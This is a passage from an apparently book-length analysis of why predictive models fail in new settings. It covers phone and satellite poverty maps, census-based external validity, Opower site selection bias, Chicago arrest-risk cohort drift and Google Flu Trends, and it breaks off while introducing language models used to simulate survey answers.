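In Afghanistan, a model using mobile phone data identified very poor households nearly as well as survey-based methods did. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review, reports an AUROC of 0.68 for the phone model, compared with 0.73 for a list of household assets and 0.71 for measured consumption. The underlying study, *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022), used data from 535 households and trained its model on the local population. Given what happened to the Rwandan model, this result is no reason to expect a model trained in another country to have worked in Afghanistan.

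### A phone model two years later in Haiti

*Time Is (Not) Money* (Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert, 2024) uses wealth data on the same 505 phone users in Haiti from 2018 and April 2021. A model trained on the 2018 survey had an R² of 0.19 for wealth in 2018 and 0.13 in 2021. The researchers call this drop model decay and suggest that the pandemic and the spread of internet messaging changed how people used their phones.

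However, the team also trained a new model on the later data, and its R² was only 0.10. The results show that the old model did better than the new one, although the abstract states the opposite. Wealth had become harder to predict from phone records, and a new model would not have helped, at least with 505 people. The old model may have had an unfair advantage, since it had learned from the same people's wealth in 2018, and most people's wealth and phone habits change slowly. To measure decay, researchers should compare an old model with a new one on the same later data, because accuracy can fall between two dates for other reasons.

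### Why the poorest look richer than they are

As with the school grades in the Fragile Families Challenge, the less a model can explain, the closer its predictions stay to the average. On a wealth map, this makes the poorest villages look richer than they are. The size of the effect follows from R². For a model whose predictions are correct on average at every predicted level, the straight line that best fits predictions to true wealth y is

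average prediction = m + R²·(y − m),

where m is the average wealth of all villages. In the data of Pettersson and colleagues, m is about 32 on a scale from 0 to 100. With an R² of 0.75, a village with a true score of 10 would get an average prediction of 15.5. With an R² of 0.33, as in the Rwandan phone study, the prediction would be about 25.

Such a map also shows too few poor villages, because its predictions vary less than true wealth does. Suppose wealth follows a bell curve and the poverty line is one standard deviation below the average, so 16% of villages are poor. A map with an R² of 0.75 would show only 12% of villages below the line, and one with an R² of 0.33 would show 4%.

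Common measures of success, such as correlation, do not show whether a model's estimates are too close to the national average. According to the news site GeekWire, the original Rwandan model's estimates for 1.5 million subscribers had a correlation of more than 90% with census data. The correlation would have been just as high if the model had halved every district's estimated distance from the national average. Averaging the estimates across a poor district does not remove this error, because the errors in its villages are mostly in the same direction.

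The published results fit this explanation but don't measure the effect directly. With a poverty line of 20, Pettersson and colleagues' predictions put 20% of poor neighbourhoods above the line and 13% of the others below it. In Haiti, the phone model had an R² of −9.9 within the poorest third of people, so its squared error there was about 11 times what it would have been if it had predicted the group's average for everyone. Some of this is because wealth varies little within any third, since R² was also negative in the middle third (−2.5), where a pull toward the average should do little harm.

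Pettersson and colleagues deal with the problem by attaching a range to each estimate. They check the ranges on surveyed neighbourhoods that the network did not train on, and widen them all until 90% contain the true value. Half of the ranges are then more than 28.7 points wide. For an average neighbourhood, a range that wide extends from the wealth level of places where people own few durable goods to that of places with televisions and refrigerators.

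The method can also leave a neighbourhood unclassified. With a limit of 5% on both kinds of error, it could classify 69% of neighbourhoods as above or below the poverty line. A government would need to send interviewers to the rest. In simulations for 17 countries, using networks trained only on other countries, combining these classifications with interviews delivered more aid per eligible neighbourhood than surveying everyone or paying everyone.

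The limits on errors hold only if the neighbourhoods used to set the ranges resemble those where the government will use the map. Pettersson and colleagues therefore recommend a small, recent survey in each new region. Their method makes surveys cheaper but does not replace them. The limits are also averages over all neighbourhoods, so errors may be more frequent in a particular region or group.

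### Maps that rank places well but miss change

A model can map wealth accurately in two years and still be wrong about which places grew richer. Village wealth changes slowly, so differences between villages are much larger than changes over time. Suppose wealth has a variance of 1 in both years and a correlation of 0.9 between them. The changes then have a variance of only 0.2. A model with an R² of 0.85 in each year has an error variance of 0.15 in each. If the two errors are uncorrelated, their variances add to 0.30, and the R² for change is 1 − 0.30/0.20 = −0.5. If the model makes similar errors about the same village in both years, with a correlation of 0.8, most of the error cancels and the R² for change is 0.7.

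Zheng and colleagues measured both kinds of accuracy with full censuses taken ten years apart in Malawi and Mozambique. The last column shows their results with all the data from the later census but only 5% of the earlier one.

| Country | R², earlier census | R², later census | R², change | R², change, little early data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi, 2008 and 2018 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
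| Mozambique, 2007 and 2017 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.29 |

Rival models often did little better than chance at predicting change. Tempov's advantage may come from its pretraining on three million pairs of images. Each pair shows the same place in different seasons of one year, and training rewards the model for representing both the same way. This should make the model less likely to mistake fields turning green after the rains for economic growth.

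Pretraining and old data also reduced the number of new examples needed. After training on Malawi's 2008 census, Tempov needed only 144 villages from a 2016 survey, a tenth of the total, to match other pretrained models that used all of them. Using each place's earlier wealth as the prediction for the later census works poorly, with an R² of 0.42 in Malawi and −0.71 in Mozambique.

Any model of this kind may miss some changes. The World Bank makes this point in a blog post about a related method that estimates poverty from older surveys. When a crisis hits, living standards can drop sharply while housing and possessions stay almost the same, so a model that uses these features predicts no change. Satellite images have a similar weakness, since a family's roof stays the same when the family loses its income. The asset index does too, because a family may keep its television through a bad year.

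Zheng and colleagues mapped wealth changes from 2015 to 2025 across almost all of Africa, including countries that supplied no survey data. The map broadly agrees with national income trends in the eight countries for which they show a comparison. But they tested predictions of change only in Malawi and Mozambique, using models trained on those countries' own censuses, so the map's accuracy elsewhere is largely unknown.

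Researchers already use such estimates to judge policies. *Temporal Dynamics of Development Aid in Africa* uses satellite-based wealth estimates from 1990 to 2019 to study how Chinese and World Bank projects affected nearby places, and cautions that the estimates contain prediction errors. These could distort the results in either direction. If the model captures only part of the real change, a successful project will seem less effective than it was. If a project builds a road and the model associates roads with wealth, the estimate can rise even if no household has become richer.

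## Measured effects carried to new countries and sites

An aid project's effect on a village's wealth is the difference between how rich the village is with the project and how rich it would have been without it. No household lives both with and without the project, so researchers estimate an average effect by comparing many households. Chance decides who receives a treatment in a randomised trial, while in a natural experiment something outside the researchers' control decides almost as randomly. A trial in one place gives only one example of how the effect depends on the place, however many people take part.

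### One natural experiment in 61 countries

Researchers rarely test the same treatment in enough places to learn how well its effect carries over to new ones. Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii (2019), in *From Local to Global*, used a natural experiment that occurs everywhere. Many parents want at least one boy and one girl, so they are more likely to have a third child if their first two are the same sex. Since a child's sex is nearly random, researchers can measure this effect by comparing mothers whose first two children are the same sex with mothers whose first two are a boy and a girl. Angrist and Evans introduced the design in 1998 with American census data. Dehejia and colleagues repeated it for 11.8 million married women aged 21 to 35 in 142 samples from 61 countries, each from one country's census in one year. In 128 samples, they also estimated the effect on whether the mother works.

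On average, having two children of the same sex raised the share of women who had a third by about 4 percentage points. The effect was larger in richer and better-educated countries and small or absent in sub-Saharan Africa, likely because most couples there have many children whatever the sex of the first two.

To predict the effect in a target country, the team fitted two models to the other samples, one for mothers whose first two children were of the same sex and one for the rest. They applied both models to every mother in the target country and averaged the difference:

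predicted effect = average of [m₁(V, W) − m₀(V, W)].

Here m₁ and m₀ are the two models' predicted chances of a third child. W is the mother's features, such as age and education, and V is her country's features, such as average income. The prediction error is the predicted effect minus the effect measured in the target country's own census.

Adjusting for W corrects for covariate shift, meaning differences in the mix of mothers between countries. This reduced the errors somewhat for third births but not for mothers' work. Adding country features (income per person, women's employment, the origin of the legal system, latitude and longitude) reduced them much more for both outcomes. The mothers' features also predicted differently from country to country, so data on individuals alone could not have corrected the predictions.

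### Which differences go with large errors

The team also predicted each sample's effect from every other single sample, adjusting only for the mothers' features. Between countries that differed by one standard deviation in education, income, women's employment, mothers' average age or the fertility rate, the error was typically 7 to 12 percentage points, well above the average effect of 4. When these differences were considered together, mothers' age and the fertility rate still mattered for third births, while women's employment mattered most for mothers' work. Errors for third births had no clear relation to geographical distance below about 10,000 km, so a neighbouring country is not necessarily the best one to predict from.

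Dehejia and colleagues found that the error for third births was close to zero on average between samples with the same country features, and took this as support for their method. The check is weaker than it looks because each pair counts in both directions. Suppose the effect is 3 points in one country and 6 in another. Predicting the first from the second gives an error of +3, the reverse gives −3, and the two average to zero whatever the reason for the difference. (Adjusting for the mothers' features makes the cancellation inexact.)

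### How the error falls as samples accumulate

To test how the number of samples affects accuracy, the team predicted the effects for each census year in order, using only earlier samples. The best method used a model of the errors to choose the single most suitable earlier sample. With few samples available, its error for third births ranged from −5 to +8 percentage points. From 1985 onwards, when 54 samples were available, it ranged from −3 to +2. Averaging all earlier samples gave larger errors. Choosing the nearest country worked reasonably well once there were many samples, especially if the method could use an earlier census from the same country.

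The team concludes that reliable prediction needed at least fifty samples. Fifty samples would cover fewer than fifty countries, since the 61 countries supplied more than two samples each on average. The censuses to be predicted also changed over time, so the larger number of earlier samples may not explain all of the improvement. An error of 3 points is still large relative to an effect of 4 points.

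As in the formula for people and societies, part of the error would remain even with endless samples, because effects differ between places with the same recorded features. By the end, when the team's samples included about 10 million women, this part was far larger than the error from limited samples. If the predicted effect is 4 points and these differences have a standard deviation of 2.5 points (an invented value), the 95% range runs from about −1 to 9 points, and only better information about the countries, not more censuses, could narrow it.

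Using more country features, however, requires more countries. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (2026) examines studies with fewer sites than site features that might change the effect. Data from such studies often cannot determine the effect in a new site, even if researchers know the effect in every old site exactly. Suppose a training programme raises employment by 2 points in a poor town with bad roads and by 6 points in a rich town with good roads. The effect in a rich town with bad roads could be 2 points if only roads matter, or 6 points if only wealth matters.

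### Ten early sites that overpredicted a hundred later ones

Unlike censuses, which cover almost every country, trials take place only where somebody agrees to run one. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, studied how much this matters using 111 randomised trials of an American energy-saving programme, with 8.6 million households in total. The company Opower sent households a letter comparing their electricity use with that of 100 neighbours in similar homes and giving energy-saving tips. The treatment was nearly the same everywhere, so differences in its effect had to come mainly from the households and their surroundings.

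Allcott used the first ten trials, with 508,000 households, to predict the average effect at the other 101 sites. He adjusted in two ways for differences in features such as house size and electric heating, and predicted first-year savings of about 1.9% and 1.7% of electricity use. The actual average was 1.26%. Applied to the whole country, the predictions would have overstated the savings by $560 million to $920 million a year.

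The adjustments did not help. Homes with electric heating had saved more in the early trials, and later sites had more of these homes, so the first method raised the predicted savings when it should have lowered them. The predictions for individual sites were not positively correlated with the actual effects.

The early sites missed the average effect at the other sites by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points, which is too much for sampling error to explain with half a million households, or for an unlucky choice of ten sites to explain. Effects at the 111 sites had a standard deviation of 0.45 points, so ten sites drawn at random would typically have missed the average of the others by about 0.15 points.

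### How sites select themselves

Opower's founders approached 50 to 100 electricity companies to find their first ten customers. According to Allcott, neither side knew much about how the effect would vary, so the companies could hardly have joined because they expected unusually large savings. Even so, the first sites were unusual in ways that increased the effect.

Companies in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to join, and households there responded more strongly. Investor-owned companies tended to wait until others had shown that the programme worked, and their customers saved less, perhaps because they were less attentive to letters from their electricity company. Managers often started with heavy users, who had more electricity to save, and expanded to other customers later. On average, each further trial by the same company had an effect 0.09 points smaller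 than the one before.

Some selection worked in the opposite direction. Large companies were more likely to join early, and the effect seems to have been smaller among their customers, possibly because city residents know their neighbours less well. A list of the reasons sites join would therefore not have been enough to work out the size of the bias. The company features Allcott measured explained just under a third of the decline in the effect between earlier and later sites.

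The bias also persisted as trials accumulated. When Allcott drew sites at random from the 111, the error in the overall average fell quickly. When he added them in the order in which they started, the error stayed well above that of the random draws until all but the last 10 to 30 sites were included. Correcting for site features was unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites. Even the full set of sites was not typical of the country. Multiplying its average effect by national spending on electricity gives first-year savings of $1.80 billion, while adjusting for the features of all 882 large electricity companies gives $1.45 billion.

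Similar selection is likely elsewhere. Allcott found that only about 2% of 1,903 microfinance institutions had taken part in randomised trials, and that those institutions differed from the rest on six of eight characteristics, such as size and age. In medicine, two large trials of an operation on the neck artery admitted only hospitals and surgeons with experience and low death rates. The operation became much more common after the trials, but death rates were higher at hospitals that had not taken part.

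### How widely the effects of aid programmes vary

Opower's letters were unusually uniform, whereas development aid programmes with the same name can differ in design and staff as well as location. Vivalt (2019), in a presentation of *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, compared results for 20 types of programme, such as school meals, microfinance and deworming. She asked how well the other studies of a programme predict a further study's result for the same outcome.

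For the median combination of programme and outcome, the prediction had the correct sign 67% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The typical error was 2.15 times the average effect. If effects follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2.15, about 68% of them are above zero, which is close to the 67% observed.

Predictions of whether an effect would be positive or negative were right at least 90% of the time for only a few combinations of intervention and outcome. These included the effect of bed nets on malaria and the effect on school enrolment of cash payments conditional on attendance. For most outcomes of microfinance and financial literacy training, predictions were only slightly better than a coin flip. A bed net works in much the same way everywhere, while the benefit of a small loan depends on what borrowers can do with the money locally.

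Programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by charities or researchers. This resembles the pattern among the electricity companies, because a charity often tests a programme before a government adopts it on a large scale. The abstract of Vivalt (2020) reports that accounting for such study characteristics reduces the variation appreciably, while the earlier presentation describes the improvement as modest. In the presentation, accounting for the single best characteristic removed about two thirds of the variation in deworming's effect on weight, but only a fifth of the variation in the effect of conditional cash payments on enrolment. The deworming result comes from only nine studies, so the best of several characteristics could fit well by chance.

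### How much of the variation is sampling noise

Each trial includes a limited number of people, so estimates would differ between places even if the true effect were the same everywhere. Much of the apparent variation could therefore be noise. According to VoxDev, a development economics outlet, evidence in social science is far less precise than the confident abstracts of papers suggest.

Researchers can test the argument by checking how much more the estimates vary than sampling error alone would produce. A common measure is Cochran's Q, which adds up the squared distances of the estimates from their weighted average, each divided by its sampling variance. If the true effect is the same everywhere, Q should be about one less than the number of estimates. For third births, Dehejia and colleagues had 142 estimates and a Q of 13,998, compared with an expected 141, so noise accounts for about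 1% of the variation. For mothers' work, Q was 224, compared with an expected 127, so noise accounts for 57%. The table compares these shares with Vivalt's figure and with a rough calculation from Allcott's average standard error of 0.18 points.

| Effect | Estimates | Share of variation due to noise |
|---|---|---|
| Two children of the same sex on third births | 142 | 1% |
| Aid programmes on various outcomes | more than 500 | 9% |
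| Energy letters on electricity use | 111 | about 16% |
| Two children of the same sex on mothers' work | 128 | 57% |

The sceptic's objection holds for mothers' work but not for third births, although both results come from the same design and largely the same women. The effect on work is tiny almost everywhere, so even a census sample measures it poorly. In smaller trials, noise can hide real differences between sites. An American job-training study had about 270 people per site, and its results were consistent with the same effect at every site. If half of 270 people receive training, the standard error of the effect is about 0.12 standard deviations of the outcome, so it would be hard to distinguish an effect of 0.1 at one site from 0.2 at another.

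Vivalt's 9% estimate for noise relies on the standard errors that the studies report. If these are too small, for instance because they don't reflect flaws in a study, the true share of noise is higher. The remaining 91% includes differences in how organisations ran the programmes as well as differences between countries.

### How many places researchers need

The number of people in a trial determines how precisely it measures the effect at its own site. Allcott's sites averaged 77,200 households. Four times as many would halve the standard error at each site but reduce the spread of the estimates only from 0.45 to about 0.42 points, because most of the spread comes from real differences between sites. But in the job-training study, more people per site would have helped a great deal.

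How many places researchers need depends on what they want to predict. Estimating the average effect of the energy letters across many sites to within 0.1 points, with 95% confidence, would take about 65 randomly chosen sites, even if the trials measured the effect at each site perfectly. This is because the true effects, with noise removed, have a standard deviation of about 0.41 points, and (1.96 × 0.41/0.1)² is about 65. For an aid programme whose effects vary as much as Vivalt's median, about 18 places would be enough to distinguish an average effect of the usual size from zero. But even the exact average would predict the correct sign for the next place only about two thirds of the time.

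Predicting the effect in a particular place therefore requires learning how effects depend on the features of places. Allcott's adjustment became useful at around 25 sites and the census predictions at around 50 samples. These thresholds come from two very different treatments, so they indicate only a rough scale. Most programmes have far fewer trials than that.

Choosing places carefully can partly make up for having few of them. In the census data, the 1980 United States sample was the best single predictor of all the others, because its features were near the middle of the range. To learn how effects vary, Dehejia and colleagues recommend adding the places that differ most from those already studied. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) proposes a way to choose sites that limits the worst-case error if the places that later adopt a policy differ from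 the tested ones in certain directions.

All such plans depend on places agreeing to take part. The organisers of the job-training study had hoped to select sites at random within groups defined by size, region and programme quality. They approached 200 sites, and 16 agreed.

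## Predictions that go out of date: arrests in Chicago and flu searches

Researchers can collect data from more places but not from the future, so every forecast relies on relationships found in past data. The census models of income and the phone models of wealth in Togo both lost accuracy within a few years. Two other cases help explain why. In Chicago, models that predicted arrests failed for children born about a decade after those in the training data. Google's estimates of flu from search terms failed within six months of their launch.

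### Chicago children born a decade apart

American courts and social agencies use risk assessment instruments, scoring rules that estimate, for example, how likely someone is to commit a crime or miss a court date. *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such models still work for people born later. It used data on 1,057 participants in a long-running study of Chicago children. The older cohort was born between 1979 and 1988, the younger one in the mid-1990s. Interviewers had asked about both cohorts at roughly the same ages, and Illinois records showed whether police arrested them between ages 17 and 24.

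The team trained models on the older cohort and applied them to the younger one. A logistic regression used six classic risk factors: sex, race or ethnicity, self-control, family poverty, and the marital status and immigrant generation of the child's caregiver. Another model used 35 features. To check the predictions, the team fitted a line through the origin to predicted and actual arrests. A slope of 1 means the predictions are at the right level overall. With a slope of 0.53, people with a predicted 40% chance of arrest have an actual chance of about 21%, so the predictions are 89% too high.

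| Model trained on the older cohort | Slope in the younger cohort | Overprediction |
|---|---|---|
| Six risk factors | 0.53 | 89% |
| 35 features | 0.64 | 56% |
| Six risk factors and arrests at 17 or 18 | 0.60 | 67% |
| 35 features and arrests at 17 or 18 | 0.74 | 35% |

The models in the last two rows predict arrests from age 19 to 24. Random forests gave similar results, and the overprediction appeared in every racial and ethnic group.

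The models ranked people better than they predicted the level of risk. The AUROC of the model with 35 features fell only from 0.73 in the older cohort to 0.71 in the younger one. Montana and colleagues argue that the rankings changed too. They trained more models on the younger cohort and compared which young people each model placed in the riskiest quarter. On average, the old and new models agreed on 53% of them, whereas random rankings would agree on 25%. Different methods trained on the older cohort agreed with each other on 65% to 98%. Part of that difference is probably ordinary learning error, because the methods trained on the older cohort all learned from the same people. Two models trained on separate samples of a few hundred people would disagree somewhat even if nothing in Chicago had changed.

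### Why known risk factors did not remove the error

If arrests had simply become rarer for everyone, correcting for the new base rate would have been enough. To check this, Montana and colleagues fitted the model with six risk factors separately to each cohort. The general level of risk did fall, and for someone with a value of zero on every feature, the chance of arrest was 32% in the older cohort's model and 15% in the younger cohort's. Several coefficients, which are positive when a feature goes with a higher chance of arrest, also changed.

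| Feature | Older cohort | Younger cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Low self-control | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Family poverty | 0.21 | −0.11 |
| Single caregiver | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Divorced, separated or widowed caregiver | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| First-generation immigrant caregiver | −0.50 | 0.45 |

The changes in the last three rows are unlikely to be due to chance, and the evidence of a change for poverty is borderline. Which coefficients change also depends on the other variables in the model, so no single row deserves much weight, but together the rows show relation shift.

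All 35 features describe the child, the family or the neighbourhood, while much of the change affected the whole city. An earlier analysis of the same data attributed the difference in arrest rates between cohorts about equally to criminal behaviour and police enforcement. A feature can correct for such a change only if the training data include outcomes under different conditions. Most people in the older cohort grew up under similar policing, so a model could not learn from their data what would happen when police made fewer arrests. Neither adding census data on the neighbourhood at three ages nor leaving out drug arrests reduced the error.

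In *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories*, Neil, Sampson and Nagin (2021) asked whether criminal records, the main input to real risk scores, would correct for differences between cohorts. The table of slopes suggests that they do only partly. A recent arrest record may help because it also reflects the recent level of police activity.

Adding more people to the older group would only have made the estimate of the old relation more precise, as adding more files from one country would in the job-centre example. Researchers need more cohorts to learn how risk changes over time, and the older group combines only three, all born within ten years. Extending a trend from those three would also have been risky, because many of the declines in arrests have since stopped or reversed.

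### Later evidence and the scores that courts use

In *Criminal Risk Assessment and the Character Trap*, an article for the magazine Vital City, Sampson (2026) reports that people born in the mid-1990s had half the arrest rate by age 20 of those born in the early to mid-1980s. Large gaps between the two groups remained after he accounted for race, family background and neighbourhood. He says the decline was strongest among the most disadvantaged, particularly poor Black youth, which fits the change in the coefficient for poverty. However, the six-factor model overpredicted least among Black participants, by 67%, compared with 104% among Latinos and 122% among white and other participants. Both findings can be true if the decline among Black youth was largest in percentage points but not in proportion to their earlier rate.

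The Chicago study did not test a score that any court uses. Its participants were a sample of the general population, whereas courts score people who already have contact with the justice system, and often predict over shorter periods. Montana and colleagues got similar results with a shorter period and longer arrest histories, but they call for tests on people with arrest or conviction records. They also note that judges, the alternative to such scores, may be just as slow to notice social change.

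These tests are worth running because New York City used an instrument from 2003 without updating it until 2020. The law article *Danger Ahead* uses the term "zombie predictions" for scores that rely on data from before bail reforms. For example, if a court has since started reminding defendants of their hearings, a model trained on older cases will overestimate how many fail to appear. The argument is plausible, but measuring the error would require recent outcomes from the courts concerned.

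### Fifty million search terms and four flu seasons

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the weekly share of doctor visits due to flu-like illness, but with a delay of one to two weeks. Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate the figure sooner. To build it, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues started with weekly counts of the 50 million most common search terms in the United States (*Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, 2009). The CDC figures covered nine regions and 128 usable weeks between September 2003 and March 2007, which makes 1,152 data points.

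The team tested every term in every region, fitting 450 million small models, and ranked the terms by how closely they followed the CDC figures. Combining the top 45 gave the best estimates for data left out of the fitting. The final model was

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁·logit(Q),

where P is the share of doctor visits due to flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that used one of the 45 terms, and logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)). In a test on 42 later weeks, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC figures.

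With 50 million candidate search terms, some will match flu rates by chance. How closely they match depends on the number of independent observations. If all 1,152 data points were independent, the best of 50 million unrelated terms would have a correlation of only about 0.16 with flu rates. But flu rises and falls over many weeks, and mostly in the same winter months across regions, so the data points are not independent. If they are equivalent to only 20 independent observations, the best unrelated term would have a correlation of about 0.87. The data covered four flu seasons, so 20 is probably more realistic than 1,152.

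Other terms follow the flu because both are more common in winter. "High school basketball" was among the top 100, and accuracy dropped sharply when the team added the 81st term, "oscar nominations". Stopping at 45 terms excluded these obvious cases, but not terms about winter illness in general. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and the CDC, reports that searches about complications such as pneumonia made up 42% of the searches behind the original model, and terms containing the word "flu" only 2%.

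### A missed pandemic and two years of overestimates

In spring 2009, a new flu virus, H1N1, spread through the United States outside the usual season. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) found in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* that Google's model detected only 3% of the illness above the normal level for the time of year. Cook and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that people searched less for complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, relative to the number of doctor visits, than in earlier years.

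A high correlation could hide this failure. In Olson and colleagues' analysis, the squared correlation for the spring wave was 0.91 because the estimates rose and fell at about the right times, even though they were far too low. After excluding two weeks of heavy news coverage, Cook and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.29.

Google retrained the model in September 2009, adding data from the first months of the pandemic. The new version used about 160 terms, 72% of which contained the word "flu". Only 11 of the terms came from the old model. The new model's typical error in the autumn wave was 0.7 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the old one. Most of that wave came after the new training data ended.

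The model later overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, according to Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*. According to Olson and colleagues, its national estimates for the winter of 2012–13 peaked three weeks late, at 10.6% of doctor visits, compared with a true peak of 6.1%. Google updated the model twice more and closed the service in 2015.

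Montana and colleagues attribute the overestimates to changes in Google's search engine. In June 2011, Google announced that it was suggesting additional search terms to users, and in February 2012 it announced that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. The same number of sick people could then produce more searches about flu, while the model still converted searches into doctor visits at the old rate. A single burst of news coverage cannot explain two years of overestimates, although news reports also led healthy people to search for flu. Olson and colleagues mention other possible causes, such as differences in the regions and age groups that each epidemic affected. Outsiders could not test these explanations fully because Google never published the list of search terms its model used.

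### Last week's figure as a forecast

Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google's estimates from March 2007 to August 2015 with a rule that has no parameters to fit. The rule predicts that this week's share of flu-related visits will equal the latest share the CDC has published. Its average error was 0.20 percentage points, and Google's was 0.38. The CDC revises its figures as late reports arrive, so a forecaster at the time would have had less accurate data. When the comparison used the first published figures where available, Google's model was still less accurate, with an error of 0.42 against the rule's 0.27.

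The researchers take this as evidence for simple rules. Jennifer Castle, in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, replies that they confuse simplicity with adaptability. Their results support her. A rule that repeats the figure from a year earlier is just as simple as the latest-figure rule, but its average error was 0.73 points. A regression that they refitted every week did about as well as the latest-figure rule, and both use the newest data.

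The rule is always a week behind, so its errors are largest when flu is spreading fastest and hospitals most need a warning.

Search data can reduce this delay if researchers keep updating the relation between searches and visits. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, corrected Google's estimates with a model that used CDC figures and search estimates from the preceding weeks. This lowered the mean squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* reports that adding Google's estimates to past flu figures, and constantly refitting the model, lowered the average error by 16% to 53%, depending on how much past data the model used. The searches therefore contained useful information about flu, and much of the original system's error came from applying a fixed relation for years.

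### Society, measurement and responses to predictions

The relation between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts can change because society changes, as when fewer young people in Chicago committed crimes, or when a new flu virus spread in spring instead of winter. The data may still be accurate in such cases.

Predictions can also go out of date because the data record something different. After Google altered its search engine, the same number of flu searches no longer indicated the same amount of illness. Arrests are harder to classify. A change in policing is a change in society for a researcher who wants to predict arrests, but a change in measurement for a judge who uses arrests to measure crime, since the same behaviour leads to fewer arrests.

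Finally, people can respond to the predictions themselves. Sampson describes a "character trap", in which a high risk score leads to someone being denied bail, a job or a flat, which makes another offence more likely. *What Do Criminal Justice Risk Assessments Actually Assess?*, from Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health, reports that adolescents had more antisocial attitudes, behaviour and peers after each arrest or conviction, all of which are among the factors that risk scores use. This supports one step of Sampson's argument, but it concerns the effects of arrests and convictions, not of risk scores. A prediction can also prevent the predicted outcome, for example if a forecast of severe flu persuades people to get vaccinated.

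People's reactions to the predictions cannot explain the errors in Chicago, because the team built its models after the events they predicted and nobody used them to make decisions. Such reactions may have contributed slightly to the flu errors if news about Google's high estimates led to more searches, but nobody has measured this.

### What the remedies cost in new examples

Correcting the base rate needs the least new data of any remedy, because it requires only the new cohort's overall arrest rate. A sample of about 540 people can estimate that rate to within 3 percentage points if it is around 15%. In the Chicago models, the fall in the general level of risk multiplies the odds of arrest by about 0.40, which turns a prediction of 40% into 21%. But the corrected model would still predict lower risk for people with an immigrant caregiver than for otherwise similar people, even though that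 coefficient had reversed sign in the new cohort.

Full retraining can also correct the coefficients, but it needs many more cases. Under the sample-size formula for prediction models, a model needs about 850 people to estimate ten quantities and about 3,000 to estimate 35, assuming an expected R² of 0.10 and an allowed shrinkage of 10%. The Chicago study had 1,057 people in total.

Researchers can save some of this cost by keeping older cases and giving them less weight. Suppose that a rate moves by a random amount with variance δ² in each period, and that one period's data measure it with a sampling variance of s². If the forecast is the average of the last k periods, its expected squared error is

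δ²(k + 1)(2k + 1)/(6k) + s²/k.

As k increases, the left-hand term grows because older data are more out of date, and the right-hand term shrinks because there are more cases. The table uses δ² = 1.

| Periods averaged (k) | Error with large samples (s² = 0.1) | Error with small samples (s² = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 21.0 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| 16 | 5.9 | 7.1 |

With large samples, the latest period alone gives the best forecast. This is true of flu, because the CDC's network recorded about 230 million doctor visits in ten years, or roughly 450,000 a week. With small samples, averaging about eight periods works better, even though some of the data are out of date.

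Montana and colleagues suggest a smoother version in which the weight of each case declines exponentially as the case gets older. With 1,000 new cases a year, halving the weight every year leaves the equivalent of 3,000 equally weighted cases, and halving it every five years leaves about 14,000. A model with the five-year halving adapts to change more slowly, but it has enough cases to estimate more coefficients.

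They also propose adding measures of the social forces that affect a whole cohort. These could in principle help a model predict a change before it happens instead of adjusting afterward, but a model can learn the effect of policing only from cohorts that grew up under different policing. The study has four cohorts, while the energy-letter trials needed about 25 sites before adjusting for site features became reliable.

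If people act on a model's predictions, retraining the model can introduce new errors. Suppose a court sends reminders to defendants with high risk scores, and half as many miss their hearings. A model retrained on these cases will rate similar defendants as less risky. If the court then stops sending them reminders, missed hearings will rise again. To avoid this, the court has to record who received a reminder and include that information in the model.

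All these remedies, even correcting the base rate, depend on how soon outcomes become known. Flu outcomes are known in a week or two, but it takes eight years to get a complete record of whether someone was arrested between the ages of 17 and 24. Even a model retrained every year therefore learns from people born at least eight years before the 17-year-olds it scores. Predicting arrests over a single year would shorten the delay but would not show who is likely to be arrested later.

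## Language models answering surveys for people in different countries

Researchers can collect survey answers much faster than arrest records, but interviews are expensive and pollsters rarely visit some countries. Since about 2023, many studies have tested whether language models can predict the answers instead. These models have already learned from large amounts of text about many countries, so they might need few or no new examples. But they may do worse for countries that people have written little about.

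### From a description to a distribution

A researcher writes a short description, such as "You are a 68-year-old man from Australia", adds a survey question with its answer options, and asks the model to answer as this person would. Repeating this for many descriptions to produce an artificial sample is called silicon sampling. Researchers can also use the probability that the model gives each option as the predicted share of a whole group that would choose it. They then compare the predicted shares with those from a real survey.

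In an invented example, a question has four ordered answers.

| Answer | Real share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very likely | 20% | 0% |
| 2, somewhat likely | 30% | 50% |
| 3, not very likely | 30% | 50% |
| 4, very unlikely | 20% | 0% |

The Wasserstein distance measures how far people would have to move along the scale to turn the prediction into the real distribution. Here, 20% of people move one step from answer 2 to answer 1, and another 20% move one step from answer 3 to answer 4, an average of 0.4 steps per person. Dividing by 3, the longest possible move, gives a distance of 0.13, where 0 is a perfect prediction. The predicted average is right (2.5), but the standard deviation of the predicted answers is only 49% of the real one.

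Other studies use a similarity score, 1 − JSD. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

JSD = ½ Σ p·log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q·log₂(q/m),

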